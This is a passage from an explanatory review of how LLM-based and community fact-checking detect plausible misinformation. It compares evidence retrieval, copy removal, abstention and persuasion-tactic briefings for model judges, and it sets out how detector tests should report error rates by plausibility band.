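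Community Notes coverage on X was still poor in October 2026. The monitoring company NewsGuard found that X displayed no note on 93.1% of the false claims it had identified there about the US midterm elections, and that only 13 posts had one (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026).

### Briefing a judge on persuasion

The persuasion tactics in a claim might offer a clue to whether it is true, even if neither people nor models have checked it. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, built a briefing on such tactics from 214,646 claims that professional fact-checkers had reviewed in 51 languages. GPT-4o labelled the tactics in each claim, and the researchers sorted them into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority and to fear. The briefing described the groups, how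 common they were and which tended to appear together. The full version added a reminder that a persuasion tactic does not by itself make a claim false.

GPT-4o-mini then rated the believability of 240 false claims and 40 true ones from 1 to 7 without looking anything up. The claims concerned eight events after its knowledge cutoff, and the model answered as each of 50 simulated American adults. The table gives its discernment in points on the 1-to-7 scale.

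| Briefing | Discernment |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| A question about whether the claim is accurate | 0.77 |
| The reminder alone | 1.00 |
| The persuasion strategies alone | 1.61 |
| The strategies and the reminder | 2.06 |

The full briefing raised the average rating of true claims from 4.03 to 4.69 and lowered the average for false claims from 3.25 to 2.63. AUC rose from 0.68 without a briefing to about 0.82 with the strategies, whether or not the reminder was included. The reminder therefore widened the gap between the ratings of true and false claims without making the model better at ranking true claims above false ones.

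The full briefing improved discernment slightly more for false claims about which the model reported no reliable knowledge. For these 108 claims, the gap widened by 1.38 points, from 0.28 to 1.66. For the 122 about which it had general knowledge of the topic, the gap widened by 1.19 points, from 1.27 to 2.46. The difference between these gains is small but welcome, since detection without evidence is weakest on unfamiliar events.

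These improvements are large for a judge that looked nothing up, but the design may have made them easier to achieve. GPT-4o wrote every false claim, whereas the researchers compiled the true ones from news outlets and official sources. The two sets were similar in length but could have differed in style, as true and false answers did in MedHallu. If they did, a briefing about persuasion would help the model tell GPT-4o's prose from a news report. The 50 simulated adults were all the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence of how the briefing would work on other claims or events.

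The persuasion strategies in the briefing are also evidence of falsehood only if they are more common in false claims than in true ones. Just 4.3% of the claims behind the briefing were rated true, which leaves few for comparison. Appeals to authority appeared in about 65% of all the claims, but an honest report also appeals to authority when it quotes a health ministry. Some plausible falsehoods, such as a chatbot's wrong closing time for a library, use no persuasion strategy at all, so the briefing would not help a judge detect them.

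Guo and colleagues also tested the briefings on 749 American adults, each of whom rated 20 of the claims. The full briefing increased people's discernment by an average of 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. The gain was 0.42 points for claims about unfamiliar topics and 0.04 points for claims about familiar ones. Average belief in true claims was almost the same with every briefing. More people dropped out when they had to read about the strategies (15% versus 8%), so those who remained may have been more motivated.

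Knowledge of persuasion can also help someone write falsehoods, so the researchers ran a stress test with 2,000 generated false claims and simulated readers. Giving the generator this knowledge raised average believability from 2.68 to 2.94 on the seven-point scale. False and misleading claims that had circulated about the same events were still slightly more believable, at 3.13. Briefing the readers more than offset the rise, and even the most believable group of generated claims fell to 0.32 points below the original 2.68. The stress test had no true claims, so the readers may have become more suspicious of all claims. That seems less likely for GPT-4o-mini, which became more willing to believe true claims when it received the full briefing in the main experiment.

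### What each defence depends on

Experiments so far have tested four main defences, including briefing the judge, and each depends on something different. The table also shows how much each defence worsens judgements of true claims. The figures for search and abstention come from Yao and colleagues' study of AI-written news, those for copied reports from Metales and colleagues, and those for briefings from Guo and colleagues. The figures for retrieval come from *Toward a Safer Web* (2025), which tested a Llama model on 5,000 false and 2,000 true headlines.

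| Defence | What it depends on | Cost to true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up evidence | Relevant documents exist and the system finds them | GPT-4o wrongly flagged 15% with search and 2% without. Llama wrongly flagged 15% with retrieval and 31% without |
| Removing copied reports | The system recognises copies, and separate sources do not collude | Acceptance fell by 2 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama 3.2 |
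| Abstaining and passing cases to people | Enough people are available to judge them | GPT-4o with search left 18% without a verdict |
| Briefing the judge | False claims use persuasion that true ones use less | Average belief rose by 0.66 points for GPT-4o-mini with the full briefing and fell by 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Flash without the reminder |

These results come from different models and claims, so they can't establish which defence does the least harm. However, they show that the same defence can protect true claims in one setting and harm them in another.

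Looking up evidence is the only one of the four that gives an automatic judge new information about the claim, so it should help most with plausible falsehoods in plain language. In *Toward a Safer Web*, retrieval raised Llama's detection rate from 53% to 99.8% and more than halved its false-positive rate. Even so, if 2% of claims were false, a detector with those error rates would catch nearly all of the 200 falsehoods in 10,000 claims but wrongly flag about 1,450 true ones, or about seven for every falsehood caught. Near-perfect detection also probably requires a collection of documents that covers almost all the falsehoods, and few collections will cover a small town's library hours or an event from this morning.

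Removing copies is a narrower defence, because it can't show whether the original report is true. A fairer test of its drawbacks would compare true claims that have one source with true claims that several journalists confirmed independently. A good system would lower its confidence only in the single-source claims.

A threshold on the relevance of the retrieved passages, or a "not sure" option, can identify claims that a detector shouldn't judge. Abstaining on these claims avoids calling true ones false, but someone else then has to check them. If GPT-4o with search screened the 10,000 claims and abstained as often as it did in Yao and colleagues' test, it would pass on about 1,800 of them. The world's fact-checking organisations complete roughly 300 checks a day in total, so they would need six days to check this batch, even if they did nothing else.

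Sending those claims to volunteers may not work well either, because the claims left over will tend to be difficult ones that volunteers avoid. Wack and colleagues suggest sending plausible claims that attract few ratings to professionals, and giving volunteers more credit for judging difficult notes. Professional fact-checkers seem open to sharing some of the work. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 fact-checkers for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* and found that they saw community notes and AI note writers as useful support but not as a replacement for their work.

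To send claims to the right people, a platform would have to predict which ones are difficult. In Wack and colleagues' data, 15 simple features of the wording, such as hedges, capital letters and names of organisations, explained only 1.1% of the variation in difficulty ratings. That result is less discouraging given that the ratings were so noisy that even a perfect predictor could have explained only about 7.5%. The number of ratings a note attracts in its first hours, which the platform already has, might predict difficulty better than the wording does.

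A briefing is the easiest defence to add, because it needs no documents or extra people, but its wording matters a great deal. When the briefing gave the strategies without the reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash's discernment on unfamiliar claims fell from 0.88 to 0.44 points, because it gave true claims lower credibility ratings without lowering its ratings of false claims. With the reminder, its discernment rose to 1.96 points.

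An even simpler change is to phrase the claim as a question. *CANDY* (2025), a benchmark of Chinese misinformation, reports that models often accept a plausible falsehood and build their explanation around it. This happened in more than 60% of the 500 flawed explanations inspected for each model. When the researchers rephrased claims as questions, only 14% of the responses contained fabricated facts. Rephrasing might make a judge less likely to accept the claim it is given, but it can't supply facts the judge lacks.

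A system could combine these defences by searching first, discounting the copies among the results, and abstaining if nothing relevant remains. It would still need a rule for handling claims that are awaiting human review. If the platform hides or labels them, it harms true claims much as a false alarm would, but if it does neither, plausible falsehoods circulate until someone reviews them.

### How to test a detector

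A single accuracy score omits most of what a buyer or platform would need to know about plausible falsehoods. A better test starts with people independently rating how plausible each claim is. The Community Notes study shows that two raters per claim are too few. At the level of agreement between its raters, the average of two believability ratings has a reliability of about 0.19, and reaching 0.80 would take about 35 raters. Fewer raters would probably be needed for a set of claims more varied than vaccine posts.

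The test should then report the detection rate and the false-positive rate for each band of plausibility. *HALLMARK* points out that the ranking of detectors in a benchmark doesn't depend on how many of its items are false. But the ranking can depend on how plausible the false items are. If a detector catches a share R₁ of less plausible falsehoods and R₂ of more plausible ones, and the second kind makes up a share w of all falsehoods, its overall detection rate is:

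R = (1 − w)R₁ + wR₂

A detector that catches 63% of less plausible falsehoods and 25% of more plausible ones catches 55% overall when a fifth of the falsehoods are the more plausible kind, and 33% when four-fifths are. Anyone who has the separate rates can calculate the overall rate to expect for their own mixture. If a detector can abstain, the test should also report how often it abstains in each plausibility band.

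The test should also include true claims that sound implausible, because a test with only ordinary true claims would miss the false alarms that implausible ones cause. Surprising news stories from after the knowledge cutoff are a natural source, provided that raters who don't know whether the stories are true find them unlikely. For each one, the test should ideally include a false claim on the same topic that people find equally unlikely and that the same kind of evidence could refute. The true and false claims should also have the same mix of human and machine authors.

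A test also needs enough true claims to estimate the detector's false-positive rate. If a detector wrongly flags none of 300 true claims, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean up to 98 false alarms in the stream of 10,000. Guo and colleagues' main experiment had 40 true claims. If a detector flags none of 40, the rate could be as high as 7%, or about 700 false alarms.

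Finally, predicting precision requires knowing what share of claims in the real stream are false. Benchmarks are a poor guide to that share. For example, 55% of the headlines used in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) are misinformation.

The same paper offers a way to estimate the share of misinformation with fewer human labels. Three inexpensive language models classify every headline, and people check a selected sample to correct the models' errors. For an interval 10 percentage points wide, the method needed 616 human labels, compared with 742 for the best alternative. An interval that wide would be of little use when the true share is near 2%, so a platform with mostly true claims would need considerably more human checking.
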